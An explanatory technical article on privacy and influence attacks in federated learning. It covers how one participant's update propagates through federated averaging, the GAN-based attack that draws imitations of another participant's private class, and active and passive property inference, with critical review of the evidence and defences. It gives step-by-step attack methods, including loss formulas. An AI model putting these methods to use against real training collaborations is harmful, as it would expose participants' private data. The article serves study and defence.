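# How one participant in federated learning can influence the models of the others

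## How the shared model carries one participant's influence to the others

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that many parties hold separately. Each party, called a participant or client, may be a phone, a hospital or a company. It trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a server, which combines them and returns the improved model to everyone. The data itself, such as photographs, messages or patient records, stays where it is. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) and designed it for phones, which hold a lot of useful and private data. By 2019 Google was using it for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for the QuickType keyboard and the "Hey Siri" voice trigger, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz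 and colleagues, 2019). Organisations had also begun to propose it for joint work on drug discovery, health records and reinsurance.

The shared model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are on some set of data. The gradient of the loss shows whether the loss rises or falls as each parameter increases, and how steeply. Each training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient. Participants in federated learning exchange numbers computed from their data, and those numbers can still reveal a good deal about the data.

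The direct forerunner of federated learning is a system described in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (Shokri and Shmatikov, 2015). Participants uploaded a chosen fraction of their parameter changes to a common server and downloaded the latest values from it, each at its own pace. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the method reached 99.14% accuracy when participants shared a tenth of their parameters and 98.71% when they shared a hundredth. A participant training alone reached 93.16%, and training on all the data in one place reached 99.17%. Shokri and Shmatikov observed that participants "influence each other's training indirectly, via the parameter server", and the gain of almost six percentage points comes from this influence. Removing it would remove the reason for taking part. But a participant with other aims can use the same channel to change what the others'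 models do and to learn something about the others' data.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues replaced the loose exchange of the 2015 system with rounds. One round of their algorithm, federated averaging, has four steps:

1. The server picks some of the participants at random and sends them the current shared model. This sending is the broadcast.
2. Each of these participants takes the shared model as its starting point and trains it on its own data, usually for many small steps.
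3. Each participant sends back its update, which is the difference between the parameters it ended with and the parameters it received. (In the original version participants send the trained model itself. The server knows the starting point, so the two come to the same thing.)
4. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the shared model, and broadcasts the new model at the start of the next round.

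Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the last step as

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G(t))

Here G(t) is the shared model that the server broadcasts in round t, and L_i is participant i's model after local training, so L_i − G(t) is that participant's update. The sum runs over the m participants that the server picked for the round, and n is the total number of participants. The global learning rate η sets how far the shared model moves. If η = n/m, the factor in front of the sum becomes 1/m, and the average of the local models replaces the old shared model entirely. With 100 participants, 10 of them picked and η = 1, the shared model moves a tenth of the way towards that average.

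The formula weights all participants equally. McMahan and colleagues instead weight each one by its share of the training examples, so a hospital with twice the patients counts double. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), which studies a participant trying to make a language model memorise a secret from someone else's data, treats this share as an implicit cap on the attacker's strength. But a participant can exceed this cap by multiplying its update to offset the averaging, and can even replace the shared model outright.

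All participants start each round from the same parameters. To test why this is needed, McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a markedly lower loss on the full training set than either original network. Averaging therefore needs a common starting point, and it is through this starting point that one participant's past update enters another participant's training.

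### Phones, institutions, and what each party sees

Avent and colleagues give orders of magnitude for the two very different scales of federated learning. In the cross-device setting, the participants are phones or similar devices, drawn from a population of a million to ten billion. The server picks between 50 and 5,000 devices for each round, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. A given phone will probably take part only once in training a given model. In the cross-silo setting, the participants are typically 2 to 100 organisations that are almost always available, can join every round, and can keep records from one round to the next.

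An attacker in a small group is much better placed to push the model and watch the response than one in a large group. A phone contributes one update among hundreds or thousands and may never receive the broadcast that follows. A hospital that is one of five equally weighted participants contributes a fifth of every average and receives every broadcast. But the organisations in a small group know one another, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that with millions of participants it is impossible to ensure that none is malicious.

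In every round it joins, a participant sees the shared model, its own data and its own update, but not the other participants' updates. The server receives all the updates in all rounds, unless cryptography hides them. Outsiders get at most the finished model. Some can only give it inputs and see the outputs, while someone who has fully compromised a device can read the model's parameters.

Researchers classify attackers by what they are willing to do. An honest-but-curious (or semi-honest) party follows the protocol and analyses whatever it receives. A malicious party also tampers with the process. For a long time, most research on malicious participants dealt with damage to the model, while research on curious ones dealt with privacy. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) combines the two in a "maliciously curious" client, which alters its own updates and then analyses the changes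 in the shared model to reconstruct other participants' data. This attacker knows the model, the number of participants and the batch size (the number of records in each training step), but has no access to anyone else's data or updates.

Participants described as "honest-but-curious" in a security claim may still be able to influence the shared model. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a participant who adds its own training objective to make the shared model better at separating data with a feature that interests the attacker. The paper still classes this participant as honest-but-curious, because in cryptography the term restricts the messages a party sends but not its inputs.

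A malicious server is a stronger attacker than any participant because it can, for example, send different parameters to different users and compare their responses, an attack that *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) aims to detect. A participant can only change the one model that everybody receives, and only by as much as its update shifts the average.

### From one update to the others' updates

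Suppose participant A submits an unusual update in round 1. The server averages it with the other updates, which shifts the shared model. In round 2, participant B, unaware of this, trains the shifted model. B's data haven't changed, but it computes its gradients at a different point, so it sends a different update than it otherwise would have. The server averages that update with the rest, and the model it broadcasts in round 3 reflects both what remains of A's change and the others' responses to it. A receives this broadcast too, so it takes two rounds for A to influence the others and see how they responded.

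To isolate the response, A has only to subtract. Melis and colleagues set out the step: the difference between two consecutive shared models is the combined update of all participants, and A knows its own part of it. In the notation above,

sum of the others' updates = (n/η)(G(t+1) − G(t)) − (L_A − G(t))

A participant can subtract its own update from the combined update to find what the others contributed. With two participants, the result is exactly what the other one sent. With more, it is a total that doesn't show who contributed what. Federated averaging hides more detail, because each update already combines many training steps over a participant's whole dataset before the server combines the updates. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) points to a second use for this subtraction. Near the end of training,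 the updates become small and change little from round to round, so the others' last total is a good forecast of their next one, and an attacker can plan its own submission around it.

Secure aggregation does not close this path. It is a cryptographic procedure that lets the server learn only an aggregate of the participants' updates, typically the sum. However, the participants receive that aggregate as part of the next shared model, and the subtraction needs nothing else. In a group of two, each participant's update is still fully visible to the other. *BlindFL* (2025) makes the same point about fully homomorphic encryption, which lets the server combine updates while they remain encrypted. It secures the data against the server but offers no defence against malicious clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that secure aggregation can even help an attacker, because a server that receives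 only sums cannot detect an abnormal update or trace it to its sender.

Two cooperating participants can also pass a message through the shared model, as Costa, Pinelli and colleagues (2021) showed in *Covert Channel Attack to Federated Learning Systems*.

### Two worked examples

A can influence the others' updates and can read their sum, but the influence does not necessarily help A read the sum. Two small examples with invented numbers show how these two abilities can be separate.

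In a simple example, four participants train a model with a single parameter w. Each holds one private number c, and the four numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 2. Each participant's loss is ½(w − c)², which is smallest when w equals c. The gradient is w − c, so one local step at a learning rate of 0.5 moves w halfway towards c. The server then takes the unweighted average of the four results. If no participant interferes, the shared value settles at 2, the mean of the four numbers.

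Now the fourth participant submits an update of +32 in one round. The other three updates are −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which cancel, so the average update is 8 and the shared value jumps from 2 to 10. After that everyone trains honestly. In the next round the four updates are −4.5, −4, −3.5 and −4, and their average lowers the value to 6. It then falls to 4 and to 3 in the following rounds. The influence fades because the distance from 2 halves each round. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues expect something similar after a one-off attempt to wreck a real model. They say the distortion lasts only a few rounds, possibly just one.

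The fourth participant can work out the sum of the others' private numbers from their reaction. The value fell by 4, so the four updates summed to −16. Its own update was −4, so the other three summed to −12. Each of those three updates is half of c − 10, so the three private numbers together, less 30, make −24, and their sum is 6. That is a real leak, but the push contributed nothing to it. At w = 2 the others' updates summed to 0, which also gives 6. The starting value contributes the same known amount to every participant's gradient, so anyone who sees the total can subtract it.

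This changes if each participant's loss is max(0, c − w), which is the remaining gap until w reaches c and zero after that. The gradient is −1 while w is below c and 0 otherwise. With the same learning rate, a participant's local step adds 0.5 to w if its c is greater than w, and nothing otherwise. The others' combined update is now 0.5 times the number of them whose c is greater than w.

| Shared value w | Others' combined update with loss ½(w − c)² | What it gives away | Others' combined update with loss max(0, c − w) | What it gives away |
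|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | The sum is 6 | 1.5 | Three numbers exceed 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | The sum is 6 | 1 | Two numbers exceed 1.5 |
| 2.5 | −0.75 | The sum is 6 | 0.5 | One number exceeds 2.5 |
| 10 | −12 | The sum is 6 | 0 | No number exceeds 10 |

Every starting value reveals the same fact with the first loss, but a new one with the second. After these four rounds, the fourth participant knows that one number lies between 0 and 1.5, one between 1.5 and 2.5, and one between 2.5 and 10. It can find all three as precisely as it likes by halving the intervals, but it still can't tell which number belongs to which participant. The push also doesn't fade here. At w = 10, none of the other participants has a reason to change the value, so it stays there until the fourth participant moves it. From there, the fourth participant can set the next value exactly.

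Influence over the starting point therefore adds to leakage only when the starting point determines which data the update reflects, as it does in neural networks. Melis and colleagues explain that the gradient for one layer is the product of the features that the layer computes from the input and the error that comes back from the layer above. Both depend on the current parameters. A record that the model already handles well produces almost no error and barely affects the update, while a record that it handles badly has a large effect. Many networks also contain units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. Such a unit passes no gradient when z is negative, so the parameters determine which records contribute a gradient through it, as in the second example.

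The attack is still difficult, because an attacker on a real network has to steer thousands or millions of parameters through an average it only partly controls, while the honest participants keep pulling the model back towards their own data.

### Measuring the influence of one participant

In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning*, Xue, Niu and colleagues (2020) tried to quantify how much one ordinary participant shifts the shared model. Their measure, Fed-Influence, is the difference between the parameters that training would have produced without a given client and the parameters it did produce. Computing it exactly would require repeating the whole training once for each client of interest, with that client left out, so they looked for an estimate that needs no retraining.

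They split the influence in two. One part comes from leaving the client out of the current round's average, and is easy to compute. The other part, which they call sequential influence, arises because the remaining clients would have started the round from a different model. This second part is the path described above, and it leads to a rule for carrying the estimate from one round to the next:

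influence(t) ≈ M × influence(t−1) + effect of leaving the client out of round t

The matrix M describes how the others' local training stretches or shrinks a difference in their starting point. It contains a factor I − ηH for each local step, where I is the identity matrix, η is here the local learning rate, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. In the one-parameter examples, the loss ½(w − c)² has curvature 1, so at a learning rate of 0.5 the factor is 0.5 and a difference halves each round. The loss max(0, c − w) consists of two straight pieces, so away from the corner where they meet, the curvature is 0, the factor is 1, and a difference persists.

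The estimate is approximate, and Xue and colleagues proved bounds on its error. If the loss curves upwards in every direction and the training steps are small enough, the bound stays fixed however long training lasts. If the loss is flat in some directions, the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the loss curves downwards somewhere, as it generally does in neural networks, or if the steps are too large, the bound grows exponentially. In one test, the estimate for a single layer rose sharply around round 125 and reached the order of 10¹¹ by round 200. This rise came from error in the calculation, not from the client's actual influence. To prevent this, they monitor each layer separately and drop the sequential part of the estimate wherever it begins to grow. This works, but the estimate then ignores, in those layers, the influence that travels through other participants.

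They then compared the estimates of each client's influence on the model's loss with its true influence, which they measured by retraining without that client. For a simple model with 1,000 clients, the correlation between estimated and true influence was 0.99 in the last round. It was 0.80 for a small network without the usual non-linear units, trained with 50 clients, and 0.62 for an ordinary image-recognition network with 100 clients. So the method ranks clients very well for the simple model but only moderately well for the image-recognition network, which is the case closest to practice.

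The influence was real but modest. When Xue and colleagues removed the 30% of clients with the least favourable influence from the simple model at round 700, final accuracy rose from 53.86% to 55.66%. Removing 5% from the image network at round 1,500 raised it from 76.10% to 76.50%. These clients all trained as the protocol prescribes, so the figures describe the ordinary influence of honest participants and do not limit how much influence someone could have by designing an update to change the model.

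Later work has tracked influence through networks without a server, where participants send their models directly to their neighbours. *DICE* (2025) measures how the effect of a single training record spreads from one participant to the next during training. According to the paper, estimators that use only the finished model miss this spread.

### What an update can give away

Any useful model reveals something about the population its training data came from. Melis and colleagues don't consider this alone a breach of privacy. In their view, a breach requires at least that an attacker learn more about the training records than about other members of the same class (one of the categories the model distinguishes). By that test, some of the results that researchers report as leakage are much more significant than others.

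The weakest is class likeness, in which the attacker obtains a typical example of a class, such as a generic woman's face from a model that sorts portraits by gender. The example resembles the training data only when all members of the class look alike, as in "photographs of Bob" or "handwritten nines". Even then, the attacker cannot tell whether a particular photograph was in the data.

Property inference goes further, letting an attacker find out whether a participant's data have a feature that the model was never meant to learn. For example, if the model's task is to recognise gender, the attacker might find out whether the people in a participant's portraits wear glasses. The attacker may also discover when a feature first appears, such as when a certain person starts appearing in a participant's photographs.

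In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. How harmful this is depends on the dataset. For example, if a model was trained only on records of patients with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record was included also learns that person's diagnosis.

The most serious result is reconstruction, in which the attacker recovers the records themselves. The usual technique is gradient inversion, a search for inputs that would have produced the observed update. In simple models, the attacker can skip the search. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that if a text model represents a message only by the words that occur in it, the non-zero entries of a participant's gradient show exactly which words the user typed. They thought a sum of many gradients from a dense network would be harder to attack, but still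 possible. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still classifies the attacks in much the same way, and lists both participants and servers as possible attackers for every kind.

The standard guarantee against such inferences is differential privacy. Under it, adding or removing one unit of data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ in many versions. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The usual way to achieve the guarantee is to add random noise during training. In federated learning, the protection depends on what counts as a unit. If the unit is one record, the guarantee limits membership inference, but an attacker can still detect a property that many of a participant's records share. Treating all of a participant's data as one unit limits every attack that Melis and colleagues studied.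 In 2018 they knew of no mechanism that could provide this participant-level guarantee to a small group and still produce an accurate model.

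## The 2017 attack that drew a private class out of an honest participant

*Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) showed how a participant can obtain pictures of a class of data it has never held. The attacker trains on imitations of the class, and an honest participant's ordinary training then helps improve the next imitations. The server is honest throughout, and the attacker sends updates in the agreed form. In the worked examples above, pushing the shared value helped the attacker only when it changed which records the others' updates reflected, and this attack aims for that kind of change in a real neural network. Hitaj and colleagues concluded that collaborative deep learning, including federated learning, is "fundamentally broken" as a way of protecting training data. Later researchers have reproduced the attack on simple images, but they disagree about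 how much it proves.

### Generative adversarial networks

The attack uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a method that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator, G, turns random numbers z into images. The discriminator, D, receives both real images and the generator's, and outputs the probability D(x) that an image x is real. Training alternates between the two networks, which have opposite goals for the same quantity:

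average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs

Each discriminator step raises this quantity by giving real images higher probabilities and generated images lower ones. Each generator step lowers it by changing the generated images so that the discriminator rates them as more likely to be real. If training succeeds, the discriminator eventually can't distinguish real images from generated ones.

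The generator never receives a real image. It learns only from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how to change an image to make it more convincing. Hitaj and colleagues compare this to a police artist who has never seen the suspect and draws the face from a witness's feedback.

### How the victim's training improves the imitations

Suppose the victim holds examples of classes a and b, while the attacker holds b and c. All participants have agreed on the network and the list of labels, so the attacker knows that a exists, though the label may be a meaningless code. The attack then runs as follows:

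1. Both participants train honestly until the shared model is reasonably accurate.
2. The attacker downloads the shared model, keeps a copy as its discriminator, and trains a generator to produce images that the copy assigns to class a.
3. The attacker labels these imitations c, adds them to its own data, trains its local model on the mixture and uploads the result.
4. The victim downloads the changed model and trains it on its real examples of a and b, as the protocol prescribes.
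5. The attacker downloads the model again and returns to step 2.

In an ordinary GAN, one person trains the discriminator on real and generated images. In this attack, the victim trains the shared model on real images labeled a, and the attacker trains it on generated images labeled c. This turns the shared model into a discriminator for class a without the victim knowing.

The victim reveals more about class a because the false labels create errors that the victim's training then corrects. In a standard classifier, the gradient at each output is the model's probability for that class minus the correct value, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that class a is handwritten threes and the model gives a real three a probability of 0.98 for a. The gradient at that output is −0.02, so the image barely affects the victim's update. The attacker then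 uploads a model trained to classify images resembling threes as c. The same real three now gets 0.60 for a and 0.38 for c, and the gradient at output a is −0.40, twenty times as large.

The attacker also learns from the correction what its imitations lack. The victim trains the model to associate the features of real threes with label a, while the attacker trains it to associate the features of the imitations with label c. For features that both share, the two effects roughly cancel. Features that only real threes have remain associated with a, so the model comes to rely on them to separate the two classes. The attacker's next copy of the model therefore gives higher scores to images with those features, and the generator learns to add them.

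### Digits, faces and an attacker without data

Hitaj and colleagues ran their experiments on the code of Shokri and Shmatikov's 2015 system, in which participants take turns downloading parameters, training and uploading. With two participants, the victim starts training from the parameters the attacker has just uploaded, without any averaging. Hitaj and colleagues also added an output to the model for the imitations, giving it eleven outputs for the ten digits. The imitations therefore had their own class, whereas in the scheme above they share class c with the attacker's real data.

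In the first experiments, the victim held the MNIST digits 0 to 4 and the attacker held 5 to 9. The attack worked when both shared all their parameters, when they downloaded all of them but uploaded only 10%, and when they downloaded and uploaded only 10%. Hitaj and colleagues printed each imitation below the most similar of the victim's training images. This makes the two easy to compare, but it also makes the imitation look more accurate than it would next to a typical training image.

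Hitaj and colleagues then used the AT&T dataset of 400 greyscale face images, ten for each of 40 people. With 20 people's faces on each side, the attacker obtained good likenesses of the victim's, though some were noisy. They attributed the noise to the small dataset, on which the model was less accurate when participants uploaded few parameters.

The attack's most striking run had 41 participants. The 40 honest ones each held the photographs of one person. The attacker had no data and trained only on its generator's output, but it still reconstructed a face from a victim's device. Two conditions helped the attacker. All participants shared all their parameters, and each class was a single person and belonged to a single participant.

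To test whether the false labels helped, Hitaj and colleagues compared the attack with a passive version in which the attacker trains a generator on the shared model but doesn't feed the imitations back. They targeted the digits 0 and 3 and trained until the model's test accuracy exceeded 97%. With the false labels, the images were clearer after only 50 passes through each participant's data. The claim that the attacker can deceive a victim into revealing more rests on this comparison, but the evidence is a few rows of pictures judged by eye, with no measure of error. Hitaj and colleagues also report that the shared model learned faster with the false labels, and that the generator began to produce good images once accuracy reached 80%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having a better model sooner. Deceiving the victim plausibly helps too, but the experiment doesn't show how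 much.

The evidence that a GAN recovers more from a model than earlier methods is also visual, but the contrast is clearer. Model inversion starts with a finished model and uses its gradient to find an input that the model assigns to the chosen class. Hitaj and colleagues tried this on a convolutional network, the usual type for images, trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images. Model inversion produced no clear digits, whereas a GAN trained alongside the same kind of network did.

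### Why record-level privacy does not address the attack

Shokri and Shmatikov had proposed protecting their system with differential privacy, adding noise to each parameter that a participant shares. Hitaj and colleagues tested this defense with different privacy budgets (ε). The attack still worked with a budget of 100 or 10 per parameter, although the models took longer to train. With a budget of 0.01, the attack failed, but the noise was so strong that the shared model never became accurate. They concluded that the attack works whenever the model learns.

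These tests cover only very weak guarantees. For a single parameter, a budget of 10 lets one record change the probability of a result by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The budgets of all shared parameters add up. The layer sizes that Hitaj and colleagues give for their digit network imply about 106,000 parameters, so even a budget of 0.01 per parameter comes to more than 1,000 for each pass through the data. They acknowledge that the budgets in Shokri and Shmatikov's system are very large and that their effect "may be questionable". They say that better techniques could bring the total down to single digits, and they expect the attack to work even then, but they didn't test it.

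This expectation is reasonable because a record-level guarantee limits how much the result can depend on any one record, and the attack doesn't need any particular record. MNIST contains roughly 6,000 training images of each digit, and removing one image of a three would not noticeably change the shared model or the imitation threes. Each imitation is a new image that resembles all the real threes, so producing it doesn't violate the guarantee.

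Such a guarantee protects a person who appears in several photographs even less than it protects the owner of a single record. If ten training photographs show the same face, removing all ten can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^(10ε). With ε = 1, which is strong protection for a single photograph, that limit is again about 22,000. Hitaj and colleagues stress that their attack shows others had applied differential privacy to the wrong unit, not that differential privacy itself is broken. They expected a guarantee covering all of a user's data to stop the attack, but they didn't know how to build a practical system with one. Google later attempted to build one for its keyboard.

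### Is collaborative training worse than central training?

From these results, Hitaj and colleagues argue that collaborative learning is less desirable than the central training it was meant to improve on. The argument has four premises:

1. When a company trains a model on pooled data, only the company can violate the users' privacy.
2. When users train a model together, any one of them can obtain images of another's private class, without the server's help.
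3. These images are so close to the private ones that obtaining them violates privacy.
4. No available protection prevents this and still lets the model learn.

The first premise holds only if the company keeps the model to itself. Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with access to an accurate model can recover typical examples of its classes, however it was trained. A company that trains centrally and then installs the model on every phone gives its users that access. Collaborative training also gives participants access to the model during training and a chance to influence it.

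The fourth premise was fair in 2017. Secure aggregation didn't help, because this attacker needs only the shared model.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow directly. The argument is based on how many parties could violate someone's privacy and leaves out how much each would learn. A user choosing between the two systems has to weigh the company in the first premise, which sees all the actual records, against the many participants in the second, who might each see only an imitation.

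The third premise is the most disputed, and Hitaj and colleagues are less sure of it than their conclusion suggests. They write that their results "may or may not be regarded as privacy violations", depending on the data. Generic medical records might reveal nothing of interest. But if all the victim's patients have cancer, the attacker sees invented patients who all have cancer, which could be a violation in some contexts. Imitations of speech recordings would be babble, though they might reveal the language or the speaker's sex.

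Melis and colleagues reject the premise more firmly. By their test, the imitations aren't a breach because they only resemble a class. In their view, the attack on digits only shows that machine learning works, since a model that recognises nines must contain what nines have in common. They also object that the attack works by fitting the shared model's representation of a class to one participant's data, which requires that participant to own all the training data for the class. They knew of no real deployment where this was the case.

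### A face and a tumour

The two sides look very different when applied to a model that recognises faces and one that recognises types of tumour.

In a face-recognition model, each class is one person. By Melis and colleagues' standard, an imitation of Bob's face is not a breach. That standard covers Bob's photographs, but he may be more concerned about his face. How much he loses depends on what the attacker already knew. If the class carries his name and his picture is public, the attacker gains almost nothing. If the label is a code, a good likeness could reveal that Bob is one of the participants, which matters if they are all patients of the same clinic. It is also quite natural here for one participant to hold all the examples of a class, since each person's photographs may well be on that person's own phone. Melis and colleagues are right that a model cannot recognise Bob without containing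 something of what he looks like, but that gives Bob a reason not to send the model to strangers.

Suppose that several hospitals train a model to identify tumour types from scans, and only one of them has cases of type a. If another hospital carries out the attack, it gets an artificial scan that shows the typical signs of type a but doesn't depict a real patient. Medical textbooks contain much the same information. The attacker doesn't learn that someone has such cases either, because the hospitals agreed on the labels beforehand. Melis and colleagues have the stronger argument here. The exception would be a type so rare that all the scans come from one or two patients, whose anatomy might then show up in the artificial scan.

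The privacy risk therefore depends mostly on how many people a class contains. A likeness of a class of thousands describes a population, but if the class contains only one person, the likeness is of that person. Reproducing the class rather than its individual records then does little to protect their privacy.

### Attacks on classes with many owners

Melis and colleagues' objection about single ownership no longer holds for attacks of this kind. *Federated Learning for Tabular Data* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on models trained on financial records, and it does not assume that one participant owns the whole target class. The attacker may even have a few records of that class. It also gives its imitations an existing label, so the model needs no additional output.

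In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, two participants held data on 5,000 bank customers between them, and the target class was customers who had taken a personal loan. These borrowers made up 1% of the attacker's records, and the other participant held most of them. From its own records, the attacker would have concluded that borrowers' incomes lay between about 50 and 150 on the dataset's scale. After 900 to 1,000 rounds, its imitations had incomes of about 100 to 200, close to the true distribution. The researchers could measure this match statistically instead of judging it by eye. For some columns, mainly those with the most influence on the classification, the imitations were closer to the real data than the output of the best purpose-built generators of synthetic tables. The attack reveals distributions, not individual customers, but a bank may well consider its borrowers' income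 profile a trade secret.

Huang, Lei and Xiang (2023), in *Mitigating Cross-client GANs-based Attack in Federated Learning*, tested the attack on images under federated averaging. Hitaj and colleagues had only assumed that it would work there, and averaging could make one participant's influence trivial. In one set-up, Huang and colleagues divided the MNIST digits evenly among ten participants and then removed the target digit from the attacker's share, so that nine honest participants held it. The attacker still obtained recognisable digits. The number of rounds it needed depended on the size of the group and the share of participants that the server picked for each round:

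| Participants | All take part | Half take part | 30% take part | 10% take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 rounds | 50 | 95 | 149 |
| 50 | 77 | 89 | 72 | 211 |
| 100 | 393 | 120 | 110 | 188 |
| 200 | Failed | Failed | 198 | 320 |

The attack always succeeded when the server averaged 60 updates or fewer per round. With 100 updates per round, it succeeded after 393 rounds in one case and failed in the other, and with 200 it failed. The attack should therefore work against a handful of hospitals, but probably not against Google-style training on phones, with up to 5,000 devices per round, unless the attacker controls many of them.

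Huang and colleagues also tried some simple defences. Sending only a tenth of the values in each update had almost no effect, which agrees with the 2017 results for 10% uploads. Strong noise stopped the attack but reduced the model's accuracy to 93.8%, from about 99% without any defence. Tight clipping stopped it too, with an accuracy of 97%. But clipping also limited what the honest participants sent, so its success doesn't prove that the attacker's push matters. Huang and colleagues report numerical errors for their reconstructions, which Hitaj and colleagues did not. They don't compare an attacker who uses false labels with one who doesn't, so how much the deception helps has still not been measured.

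Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, repeated the original version with the additional output. With ten participants, they got clear images of the digit 3 after three rounds. With 100 participants, the images were worse but still recognisable. The attack failed on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, but they hadn't tuned its settings. They also consider the attack unrealistic because an ordinary participant has no authority to add an output to the shared model. This criticism of the 2017 experiments is fair, but it doesn't apply to the versions that reuse an existing label.

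Huang and colleagues also had poor results on CIFAR-10. They explain that photographs of cars differ from one another far more than handwritten 1s do. The attack thus works best on classes whose members look alike. They note that faces, fingerprints and irises have this property.

Researchers still use the attack, including to test defences. In the experiments in *LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026), every participant except the attacker holds the private class. The attacker sends only honest updates and trains a generator on the shared model. Li and colleagues measured the result by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. A lower value means a closer match. For the private class in CIFAR-10, the distance was 52.77 without protection, 110.65 when participants added standard differential-privacy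 noise to their models, and 121.02 with Li and colleagues' own method, which varies the noise from layer to layer. A passive participant therefore gets a noticeably better likeness from the unprotected model, even of a class that many others hold. But the distance compares whole sets of images, so it can't show that the attacker recovered anyone's actual picture.

Without the single-owner assumption, the attack applies to ordinary groups in which many participants have data on the same class. But the more participants hold the class, the less the likeness reveals about any one of them, which strengthens Melis and colleagues' first objection.

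Some descriptions of the attack overlook this limit. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, states that a GAN lets an attacker determine whether a particular record was in a participant's training data, but a convincing likeness doesn't establish that. The survey also says that the attack tested by Huang and colleagues reconstructed medical images, but their experiments used only digits, faces and CIFAR-10.

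Other recent attacks try to recover the records themselves. *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (2025) describes a generative model that the attacker trains in advance to turn gradients back into the data that produced them. The attacker needs only the ability to inject data into one compromised participant to reconstruct data from other participants as well. The "maliciously curious" client of *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* has the same aim. Where such attacks succeed, one can no longer argue that the attacker has only a likeness.

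## Testing honest participants for a hidden property or a particular record

An attacker can learn something harmful about someone's data without recovering it, such as whether the people in another participant's photographs wear glasses or whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. A participant can try to find this out just by watching the shared model. It can also change the model first, so that honest participants whose data have the property or include the record respond differently from those whose data don't. In published tests, changing the model raises the attack's score by about three to almost twenty percentage points, though part of that range probably comes from differences in how researchers score the attacks.

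### Recognising a property in others' updates

To test for glasses, an attacker needs its own portraits of people with and without them. These auxiliary data have to come from the same class as the target's data (women's portraits, for example), but they can show entirely different people. Melis and colleagues use them to build a classifier for updates:

1. At each broadcast, the attacker computes one gradient on a batch of portraits with glasses and another on a batch without, and labels each gradient accordingly.
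2. When it has enough labelled gradients, it trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart.
3. It subtracts its own update from the change in the shared model and gives the remainder to the classifier.

The attacker trains honestly throughout, so this version is passive. The attacker averages the classifier's scores over many rounds to judge a participant's whole dataset rather than one batch.

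Melis and colleagues report most results as an AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random update computed from data with the property than to a random one computed from data without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. In one test, two participants trained a model to recognise gender and exchanged an update after every batch. The AUC was 0.94 for eyeglasses and 1.0 for sunglasses, although sunglasses had almost no correlation with gender in these photographs. The task was fairly easy because half of the target's batches contained only people with the property and the other half contained none. When the classifier had to detect a particular person who appeared in only half of a batch's photographs, the AUC still exceeded 0.8 for three of the five people tested.

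The attack exploits information that a model picks up during training but has no obvious use for, such as whether a person is wearing sunglasses when the task is to recognise gender. When Melis and colleagues plotted the internal features of a gender-recognition network, the early layers grouped the images by properties unrelated to the task, and only the later layers grouped them by gender.

The same classifier can show when a property first appears. In another two-party test, photographs of two people appeared in the target's data in alternating stretches of 500 training steps. The classifier's score for each person was highest when that person's photographs were present, and its score for a third person, who never appeared, stayed very low. Melis and colleagues then tried federated averaging. A new participant joined after 250 rounds with photographs of one person, and the attacker's scores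 immediately rose from around 0 to almost 1. An attacker who knows who joined, and when, can also guess whose photographs they are.

### Training the shared model to separate the property

The passive test fails if the model doesn't separate records by the property internally. In the active version, the attacker teaches it to. It adds a second output to its local copy of the network, which predicts the property from the last layer's features, and trains the copy on both tasks at once:

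attacker's loss = α·L(x, y) + (1 − α)·L(x, p)

Here x is a record, y its label for the shared task and p its label for the property. For example, the first term might measure how badly the model recognises gender, and the second how badly it recognises glasses. The attacker therefore needs auxiliary data with both labels. The attacker keeps the second output private and uploads only the changes to the shared parameters, so the shared model still has the agreed form, unlike in the original GAN attack.

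Training on the second term pushes the features of people with glasses away from those of people without. An honest participant's gradient for a layer is the product of the features and the error, so the separation also affects its gradients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model makes the same error of 0.5 on portraits of two women, only one of whom wears glasses. At first, the feature that responds to glasses is 0.1 for the woman with glasses and −0.1 for the other. The gradients for the weight attached to this feature are then 0.05 and −0.05, a gap that ordinary variation between portraits could easily hide. After the attacker's training, the features are 2 and −2, and the gradients are 1 and −1. The honest participant has followed the protocol and trained only for gender, but its update now clearly shows whether the woman in the portrait wears glasses. Its training is also unlikely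 to undo the separation, since glasses barely affect the gender task.

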